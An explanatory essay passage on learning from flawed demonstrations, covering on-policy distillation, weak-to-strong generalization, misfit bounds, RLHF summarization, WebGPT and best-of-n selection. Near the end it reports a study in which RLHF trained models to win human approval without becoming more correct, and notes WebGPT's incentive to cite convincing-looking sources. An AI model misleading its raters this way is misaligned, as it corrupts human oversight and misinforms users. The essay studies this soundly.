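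The noisy teacher had all the knowledge of the clean one. At a temperature of 4, a token that was 9,000 times as likely as another becomes only about 10 times as likely, and thousands of unlikely tokens can together outweigh the good one. But the tokens keep the same order, from most to least likely. The student could recover some of the teacher's knowledge because its own attempts stayed sensible enough for the teacher's preferences to be useful.

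### Whether the teacher is needed at all

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) question whether the gains from on-policy distillation come from the teacher. They trained Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B model with larger Qwen models as teachers. On 500 problems, they checked whether the teacher scored the student's final answer positively when it was correct and negatively when it was wrong. The score had the wrong sign 30.6 per cent of the time for the smallest teacher and 50.6 per cent for the largest, which scored nearly everything negatively.

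These errors hardly affected training. The student improved about equally on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, whether it trained on all attempts, only those with wrong signs, or only those without. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20 per cent of tokens the student considered least likely. This worked about as well as standard distillation. When they made the penalty larger at points where the student was more uncertain, the student reached 50.0 per cent, compared with 35.13 per cent for distillation.

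Making a model's least likely tokens even less likely is similar to lowering its temperature, which also helped the chess models. Doing so can bring out abilities the student already has but can't add new ones. Ding and Zhang had switched off the student's built-in mode for long reasoning, and its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens under the fixed penalty, so the training may largely have restored an existing ability.

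This objection is weak for the addition experiment, where the student had to learn the task from the teacher's answers. It is stronger for GSM8K, because the student could already solve some of the problems and Sriraman and colleagues did not test a version of NAIL without a teacher.

### Why voting works in one case and fails in the other

Zhang and colleagues proved that a greedy clone of a demonstrator who makes only random slips never slips. Their proof assumes unlimited data in every situation, so it is consistent with the exponential bound. In the corridor, about 6,000 of a million recordings would reach the last room, and the clone could easily find the right door by taking the most common choice among them. With 100 recordings, most likely none would reach that room, and the clone would have no examples of which door to choose.

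A blunder in chess also does less harm to a dataset than a slip in the corridor, because both players usually go on choosing sensible moves and the rest of the game still contains useful examples. Slips do the most harm when they are frequent, the task is long and nothing after a slip is worth copying.

### How well the model fits human writers

Some of these assumptions fit human-written answers well. Sriraman and colleagues mention typos and other minor errors in human text as a source of noise. Each line of a worked solution is another chance for the writer to make a mistake, and developers usually judge the trained model by whether its answers are right, not by how closely it reproduces the writers' errors.

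Other assumptions fit written text less well. Writers can correct mistakes before submitting an answer, so the finished text has fewer slips than the process that produced it. A typo rarely ruins the paragraphs that follow. The bound for unknown noise requires a single correct next word, which an essay doesn't have. If most writers share a misconception, more recordings or more questions can't correct it without other information.

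Questioning human writers this way would also be very expensive. The teacher in these experiments was a program that could comment on every token. With 400,000 prompts and answers of up to 1,024 tokens, one round of training could require about 400 million comments. Checking only the final answers, as is done when training a model on its own correct solutions, takes at most one judgement per attempt.

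## Strong pretrained models fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels

The students in the arithmetic and mathematics experiments started with less knowledge than their teachers. The opposite is often true when a company hires people to write answers for fine-tuning a large pretrained model, because the model was trained on far more text than any of the writers has read. Fine-tuning on flawed answers might lower the model's performance to the writers' level, or it might leave the model's knowledge intact and only train it to do a particular task.

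Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test of this at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it label the other half. Then they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Each label is in effect a very short demonstration, and the larger model learns from it with the ordinary cloning loss. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

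The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense, all converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. The data for this third task came from the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

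To measure success, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels and calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}.$$

Here "weak" is the teacher's score and "strong" is the score of a copy of the student model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the copy trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and that copy, or 0.6. A student that reproduced its teacher's answers exactly would recover 0.

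The measure doesn't account for what the strong model could do before fine-tuning. If the model had already scored 75 with a simple prompt, training would have lowered its score by 3 points while still recovering 0.6 of the gap. Something similar happened in chess, where some large students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Their pretraining data had included many games by players rated 1800 or higher, so they already had some skill that fine-tuning could reduce. Flawed labels can therefore worsen the performance of a model that starts out better than its teacher, even if it still outperforms the teacher afterward.

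### How much of the gap the students recovered

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 0.2 with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | Recovers less |
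| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Little or no improvement |

On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues got much better results by adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. Let $f_w$ be the teacher's probability that the answer is yes, $f$ the student's, and $\hat f$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards a blend of the two opinions:

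$$L = \text{CE}\big(f,\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for matching probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student leans towards yes. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the teacher what the task is.

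With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, whose own predictions are less reliable. The rounding rule also assumes that half the answers in each batch are yes, which works for balanced yes-or-no questions but has no obvious counterpart for essays.

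For chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each providing labels for a slightly larger one, and this helped the largest students most. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, ignoring which ones people had preferred. This raised recovery by 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping training at the best point raised it to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

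### Which mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge the student already has from pretraining. The labels specify the task, and the student performs it using better knowledge than its teacher had. The teacher's mistakes come from the limits of a smaller network and have little pattern that the student can pick up, so they are harder to learn than the task itself.

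One experiment supports the first half of this explanation. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72 per cent of the time on average when applied to the strong models before any fine-tuning, compared with 82 per cent for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the weak labels before training the probes on correct ones, accuracy was 78 per cent. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to predict from the activations, even where the model's outputs repeated the teacher's mistakes.

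The students repeated some of their teachers' errors. Agreement between student and teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if they share errors. For example, if a teacher is right on 70 per cent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must have repeated at least a third of the teacher's errors. Larger students repeated fewer, although they had more capacity to learn them.

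The student also copied the teacher more as training went on. When the two were far apart in size, accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 0.15 of the gap with plain fine-tuning, and about 0.05 with the confidence loss. With unlimited data and training, plain fine-tuning should imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap, much as the averaging result predicts for an exact clone.

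Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by training simple classifiers, as teachers and students, on a strong model's internal features for a set of science questions. The teachers used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its teacher exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than its teacher. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, to the same overall accuracy, the student scored far above its labels because independent errors cancel out. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original performance, which means it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

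In a cruder test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding to each prompt a sentence stating the teacher's answer. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

### Gain and disagreement

If a student improves by failing to copy mistakes, its improvement should be related to how much it disagrees with its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for tasks where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. Write $E$ for the average squared error against the truth and $M$ for the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions, which they call the misfit. Then

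$$E_{\text{student}} \le E_{\text{weak}} - M.$$

Suppose two molecules both have a solubility of 5, and the student's pretraining has correctly led it to treat them as the same. The teacher predicts 4 for one and 8 for the other. The student must predict the same number for both, and 6 fits the teacher's predictions best. The teacher's average squared error is $(1+9)/2 = 5$, the misfit between student and teacher is $(4+4)/2 = 4$, and the student's average squared error is 1. The student has removed the error that came from the teacher's false distinction between the molecules, but it has kept the teacher's average overestimate of 1.

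The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The functions that the student can represent form a region, and the teacher's function lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the true function is in the region, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the teacher to the true function is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

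This requires the region to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. The region is convex when fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not when it changes every layer, as in Burns and colleagues' main experiments. The student must also find the best fit to the teacher's labels. Charikar and colleagues relax this condition and the one about the truth, but their result then has extra error terms.

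Those terms can matter. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the gain followed the misfit closely, but on one dataset the best student's error was 1.07, while the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90. Ranking students by this difference was still useful, because the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error.

A student's disagreement with its teacher is not by itself evidence of improvement. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the student had the worse representation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same happened when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the smaller network then learned the better representation. In this theory, a student is strong if it has the better representation, whatever its size.

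*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss. Averaging several strong models replaces the convexity condition and adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

Experiments with language models suggest the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that students tended to gain more from training when they were less similar to their teachers beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. It also finds that training draws out knowledge the student already had and adds some that only the teacher had. A student that combined both could outperform the copy trained on correct labels, so that copy is not a true upper limit.

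### Whether the result depends on the setup

The strong models' pretraining data probably included text close to many of the benchmark questions, with answers written by people. Burns and colleagues say this leakage may make their results too optimistic about future models whose abilities exceed anything in human text. To test this, they used image models pretrained without labels. They labelled the training images with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy. A student built on the stronger of two such pretrained models reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent with correct labels, so it recovered 0.42 of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels.

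Leakage is a less serious problem when the question is about hired writers, because a real pretrained model has also read answers by people who knew more than the writers do, and a developer wants to use those answers. But leakage means the experiments are about bringing out abilities the model already has rather than creating new ones.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, support this reading. They repeated the experiment with hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, but students began to do so fairly abruptly once pretraining had gone far enough. In their mathematical model, a student with enough pretraining improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak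 to strong generalization* (2025) proves that training on biased labels does not in general converge on the truth, however many labels there are.

A more damaging objection is that small models and people make different mistakes. *CritICL* (2026) compares how models fail and finds that weak and strong models from the same family fail in similar ways, while models from different families overlap much less. There is little reason to expect people's mistakes to match a model's either. Pretrained models have also had much practice at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions, and almost none at predicting a particular small model's output. Human errors may therefore be among the easiest for a student to copy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too favourable.

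### Replications and attempts to close the gap

Researchers at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the language experiments with public models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student recovered part of the gap on all 21 datasets that had room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of them, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original study, where the confidence loss made little difference at about these sizes. Neither retraining the student on its own improved labels nor removing the most suspicious 10 per cent of labels helped consistently.

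Other groups have had more success with filtering. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to recognise questions the strong student can already answer, and use the student's own answers for those. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a separate set of correctly labelled examples to train a network to predict which of the teacher's labels are right, then trains the student only on the most trustworthy ones. But *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that discarding wrong labels in mathematics can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard problems. Its two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and recovers up to the whole gap for some models.

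A strong model can also do worse than the weak model whose labels it was trained on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests classifiers that flag unwanted material in training data. Strong classifiers that judged single tokens improved on their weak labels, but those that judged whole documents did consistently worse than the weak model.

AI agents nearly closed the gap on one task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on a smaller one's labels to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. One of the agents' methods kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best matched how the student's activations grouped the data. Another estimated how likely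 the teacher was to be wrong on each example and combined this estimate with the student's prediction.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test answers indirectly guided their search. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student's initial judgements were much poorer.

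When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They found that the base model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had measured those preferences only through a one-token choice between A and B, so a better way of eliciting them might have revealed more. Still, both disappointing results fit the idea that a student model can correct its teacher only where its own judgements are already usable.

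### From labels to written answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short answers, often a single yes or no. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whole responses. A small model solved school mathematics problems, wrote database queries and replied to general instructions, and a larger model was trained on its responses by SFT. The models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model beat its teacher on every task, but it also learned some of the teacher's errors and performed well below a copy trained on correct responses.

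In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), strong models trained on a weak model's attempts at interactive tasks with many steps also did better than the weak model. Searching for the best combination of steps from different attempts improved them further.

Ye and colleagues then added preference comparisons, also from a small, unreliable model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, gave little or no further improvement, though it helped when the comparisons were always correct. Using the same unreliable model to repair the demonstrations worked better. Whenever that model rated the student's response above the original, they added the student's response to the dataset, then ran SFT again. The student improved from one round to the next.

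A repeat of the comparison used a 70-billion-parameter student and had people write and judge responses under time pressure. Repairing the dataset again improved on plain SFT and beat DPO. Hurried people resemble hired writers more than a small model does, but mistakes made in haste may be easier to correct than mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge.

A long response also gives the student much more to copy than a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit of information about the teacher. A 500-token response gives the student 500 tokens to predict, and these reflect how its writer explains, hedges and stops. Some of these habits lower the quality of an answer without making it wrong, and a pretrained model can pick them up easily because it has read millions of similar writers. A student might therefore get more facts right than the people who taught it and still write no better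 than they do.

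## Summaries and web answers that people preferred to the human originals

To write better than the people it learned from, a model needs information about which writing is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) got this information from paid raters. Their model was the first clear case of a language model whose text people preferred to the human examples it had learned from.

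The task was to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Users there often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), so millions of posts come with a summary by the person who wrote them. The OpenAI researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships.

These summaries, which the researchers call references, are the demonstrations. The supervised baselines are pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to imitate the references with the ordinary cloning loss. Stiennon and colleagues expected that training with this loss would fall short of producing good writing, partly because the loss does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

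### Training on comparisons

The raters were freelancers and staff of two labelling companies, whom the researchers trained and supervised closely. A rater first read two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities the rater would have missed after reading the post. The rater then read the post and marked the better summary. The project collected 64,832 such comparisons. In one check, raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

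The summaries came from the Reddit authors, the clones and successive versions of the improved model. After each batch of comparisons, the researchers retrained the reward model on all those collected so far. The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model, with an extra layer that turned its internal activations into a single score. The researchers trained it with the same pairwise loss as T-REX, so when one summary scores a point higher than another, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a rater will prefer it.

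Reinforcement learning then starts from the supervised model. The policy writes a summary $y$ of a post $x$, the reward model scores the whole summary, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for departing from the supervised model, which grows as the new policy makes a summary more probable than the supervised model did. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.05$, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended with a divergence of 14. Its typical summary was therefore about 1.2 million times as probable as under the supervised model, and the penalty was 0.7 points.

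The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one way of writing. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, which matters because optimising too hard against that model's scores eventually makes the summaries worse. This stage needs posts but no human summaries, so it could also use posts whose own summaries had been too short or too long for the supervised data.

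### How the summaries compared with the originals

An exact clone should win half its comparisons with its demonstrators. Its summary and theirs are drawn from the same distribution, so neither is more likely to be better.

Raters preferred the 13-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries to the human-written references 43 per cent of the time. A model a tenth of the size, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on human feedback, and raters preferred its summaries to the references 61 per cent of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 70 per cent.

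Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45 per cent of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20 per cent of those from a supervised model of the same size, and 23 per cent of the references. The supervised model thus earned the top score nearly as often as its demonstrators did, as the averaging result predicts. The feedback model improved most on coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary contained.

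The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each rater's choice from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the feedback models' win rates by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger model at about 65 per cent. For models of that size, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models.

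The supervised models already used greedy sampling, which worked better here than higher temperatures. With greedy sampling, two of the chess clones became stronger than every player in their data, but the summary clones stayed slightly below the average reference summary. Good summaries of a post, like good essays, rarely share their wording, so greedy sampling is a poor way to take a majority vote among their writers. Reddit users may also share faults, such as leaving out context that seems obvious to them.

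The strongest objection is that the human labour on the two sides differed in quality. Trained raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, while the demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent as much labour on writing good summaries and then cloned those, but they could not afford to do this. The raters also judged how well a summary informs someone who can't see the post, whereas Reddit users write for readers who have the post in front of them. The feedback model had learned the raters' standard, which the Reddit users had not been told about.

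### What weak references explain

On news articles, a clone beat its reference summaries without being trained on any human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score several kinds of summary for articles in the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which pairs each article with the bullet-point highlights that the news site printed beside it.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Quality (1 to 7) |
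|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on the highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| The highlights themselves | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI's supervised model, fine-tuned on the highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| Feedback model trained only on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model trained only on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

T5, a Google model trained to imitate the highlights, outscored them at almost the same length. The article's first three sentences also outscored the highlights, even after a correction for length, which suggests that the highlights are easy to beat. The researchers examined 143 comparisons between the highlights and the opening sentences, and found 20 in which the rater strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of these 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because they assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10 of them,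 the highlights included information that was not in the article.

A model that sees only the article can avoid the second fault by copying from it. By one measure of overlap, 69 per cent of the word pairs in T5's summaries came from the article, compared with 37 per cent for the highlights. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's clone copied almost as much and still scored slightly below the highlights.

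Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found the same pattern with other raters and another clone, Pegasus. On CNN/DailyMail, raters judged 97 per cent of its summaries faithful to the article, against 84 per cent of the references. On XSUM, a set of BBC articles with their opening sentences as references, the figures were 57 and 37 per cent. Pegasus also scored higher for coherence and relevance on both datasets. A clone can therefore beat its average demonstration when it only partly learns the demonstrations' faults. Pegasus did learn some of those faults. An instruction-following OpenAI model that had not been trained on the BBC references summarised the articles faithfully 97 per cent of the time, and this fell to 77 per cent when it was shown five of the references as examples.

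The Reddit reference summaries were also weak, though clones still did not beat them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid experienced workers to write new summaries of Reddit posts from the same source, and raters preferred these to the originals 72 per cent of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons, so we can roughly estimate how the feedback models would have done against paid writers. Paid writers beat the Reddit authors with odds of 2.57 to 1, and the small feedback model beat the Reddit authors with odds of 1.56 to 1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives odds of 0.61 to 1, so the small model would beat the paid writers about 38 per cent of the time. The larger model would win about 48 per cent of the time. These estimates are only approximate because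 the two studies used different raters, but they suggest that much of the small model's 61 per cent win rate against the Reddit authors reflects the standard of the Reddit summaries, and that the larger model wrote about as well as a careful paid writer.

### Answers compared with the demonstrators' own

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison in *WebGPT*, also at OpenAI. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-only web browser. The model types commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then writes an answer that cites its quotations. Pretraining does not teach these commands, so the model has to learn them from demonstrations.

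Fifty-six contractors, most with a university degree, provided about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers. The instructions for writing demonstrations and for comparing answers stressed very similar criteria, so the demonstrators knew roughly how raters would judge an answer. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10.

The researchers cloned the demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the clone, as in the summary work. They also used it for best-of-n, in which the clone writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

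Raters preferred the answers of the clone with best-of-64 to the demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time. New raters, given minimal instructions and answers without citations, preferred the clone's answers to the forum's highest-voted ones 69 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the first result, partly because many forum questions receive only a few low-effort answers. They write that they would not expect imitation alone to pass 50 per cent, except perhaps by producing a "less noisy policy", as lower temperatures did in chess.

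The published comparisons with the demonstrators include only models that used best-of-n. In other comparisons, people preferred best-of-64 to the clone alone 68 per cent of the time, and the reinforcement-learning policy to the clone 58 per cent of the time. Multiplying the odds as before gives an estimate of how each version would compare with the demonstrators.

| Version of the largest model | Against the clone (%) | Against the demonstrators (%) |
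|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 50 | about 37 (estimate) |
| Clone and reinforcement learning | 58 | about 45 (estimate) |
| Clone and best-of-64 | 68 | 56 |

If these estimates are roughly right, the clone did much worse than its average demonstrator, reinforcement learning made up most of the difference, and only best-of-n did better than the average demonstrator. The clone was fairly strong because the researchers had tuned its sampling temperature and training time. This tuning closed much of the gap they first saw between the clone and reinforcement learning.

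Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the clone's score by only about 0.13 points, which corresponds to beating the previous version 53 per cent of the time. Matching the gain from best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or about 350,000 demonstrations, if the trend continued. Collecting the comparisons used to train the reward model took about 2,700 hours.

The 56 per cent figure is for comparisons with the average demonstration. Five contractors provided about half of the data, and Nakano and colleagues do not report how the model fared against the best of them. The demonstrators submitted one answer per question, while the model wrote 64. The two were rated about equally accurate, but raters checked claims only against the cited sources or common knowledge. The researchers warn that this encourages a model to pick sources that look convincing. On TruthfulQA, a set of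 questions designed around common misconceptions, the model gave true answers 75 per cent of the time, less often than people do.

### What the best of several drafts can do

Suppose the quality of a clone's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a perfect judge picks the best of $n$. A single answer averages 0.5. The best of $n$ falls below some level $t$ only if all $n$ answers do, which has probability $t^n$. The best answer therefore has probability density $n t^{n-1}$, and its average quality is

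$$\int_0^1 t \cdot n t^{n-1}\,dt = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For four answers this is 0.8, and for 64 it is 0.985. However the marks are distributed, quality is evenly spread if it means an answer's rank among everything the clone might write. The best of four is then better, on average, than 80 per cent of the clone's answers. If the clone copied its demonstrators exactly, the best of four would also beat 80 per cent of theirs.

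The same density shows how far selection moves the output away from the clone. The divergence is the average of $\log(n t^{n-1})$ over the selected answers. Since the average of $\log t$ over those answers is $-1/n$, this comes to

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of four answers gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the model that wrote them, and choosing the best of 64 gives 3.2. The two main policies trained with human feedback to summarise Reddit posts ended at 14 and 18. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n and found that, at the same average reward, its summaries were about as good as those from reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the supervised model.

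*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model gives one good and one bad answer with equal probability, selection can at most return the good one every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long texts. Returns also diminish as $n$ increases, because the gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of $n$ (*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, 2025).

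Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the clone at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, because $n+1$ answers from the same source are equally likely to be the best and the fresh one is therefore best with probability $1/(n+1)$. For 64 answers the limit is 98.5 per cent, far above WebGPT's 68 per cent. Some of the shortfall comes from the reward model's mistakes and some from the raters, who agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time, so even a perfect choice would often lose.

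Selection, like a robot's practice, can only use what the clone sometimes produces. If one answer in a hundred is excellent, 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one excellent answer.

Best-of-n generates and scores every draft each time someone asks a question, while reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n still did better in their experiment. A model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by clones and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the reinforcement-learning policy's answers. Combining the two methods added little, perhaps because reinforcement learning had made the policy's answers less varied, which left best-of-n less to choose from.

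### Cloning better examples

Plain supervised fine-tuning can also benefit from human judgement if that judgement is used to improve the training examples. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarise 100 Reddit posts. They wrote comments on what was wrong with each summary, and InstructGPT used each comment to write 20 revisions. A program kept the revision closest in meaning to the comment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions.

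On 100 new posts, raters preferred summaries from the model fine-tuned on the revisions to the Reddit posters' own 51 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. Fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries gave 44 per cent. Raters had preferred the revisions to the posters' summaries 54 per cent of the time, so the clone did about as well as its training examples, and the improvement over fine-tuning on unrevised summaries came from better examples.

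The larger 2023 study repeated this with 5,000 posts. Hired workers wrote the comments, compared pairs of summaries and wrote the new summaries described earlier, which were a much stronger standard.

| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the paid writers' (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, single draft | 22.5 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's summaries | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the paid writers' summaries | 28.9 |
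| GPT-3 fine-tuned on selected revisions | 31.3 |
| The same, with best-of-64 | 50.8 |

Without best-of-n, none of the fine-tuned models came close to the paid writers, not even the one fine-tuned on those writers' own summaries. Careful human writing seems hard to copy from 5,000 examples. The revisions were worse than the paid writers' summaries, but fine-tuning on the revisions worked at least as well, perhaps because another model had written them. GPT-3 predicted their wording more accurately, so it may have lost less quality in copying them.

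With 100 examples, fine-tuning on revisions no longer beat the instruction-following model, as it had in 2022. Choosing the revision closest to the comment worked no better than choosing at random, so the researchers had a language model judge the revisions instead. They suspect the results differed because they had written the 2022 comments themselves, and those comments often spelled out what the summary should contain.

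This study also partly supplies the baseline that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. A reward model trained on the workers' comparisons picked the best of 64 drafts by the instruction-following model, and the results beat those of every fine-tuned model that wrote a single draft, including the clone of the paid writers. For the same number of posts, comparisons helped more than good demonstrations, but this method required 64 drafts per summary.

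Raters have not always preferred human summaries to a model's, even when the human references were better. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarise news articles, and raters judged the best model's summaries about equal to the writers'. Individual raters consistently favoured one or the other, so an even overall result can come from raters who disagree about style. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites work in which people preferred model summaries to freelance writers' up to 84 per cent of the time.

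A win rate also depends on what raters notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised people's approval of answers and programs while hardly improving their correctness. Their raters had three to ten minutes per item. That is enough time to check summaries of a short Reddit post against the post itself, so this doubt applies less to the preference for the feedback model's summaries than to the preference for WebGPT's answers.

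## Llama 2 and the move from written answers to comparisons

In 2023 Meta was turning Llama 2, a family of pretrained language models with up to 70 billion parameters, into a chat assistant. Like OpenAI's summary researchers, but on a much larger scale, it had to choose between paying people to write answers and paying them to compare answers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that the team began SFT with public instruction data and found much of it too poor and too uniform. The model improved notably when the team set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand better ones, written by annotators hired through outside vendors.

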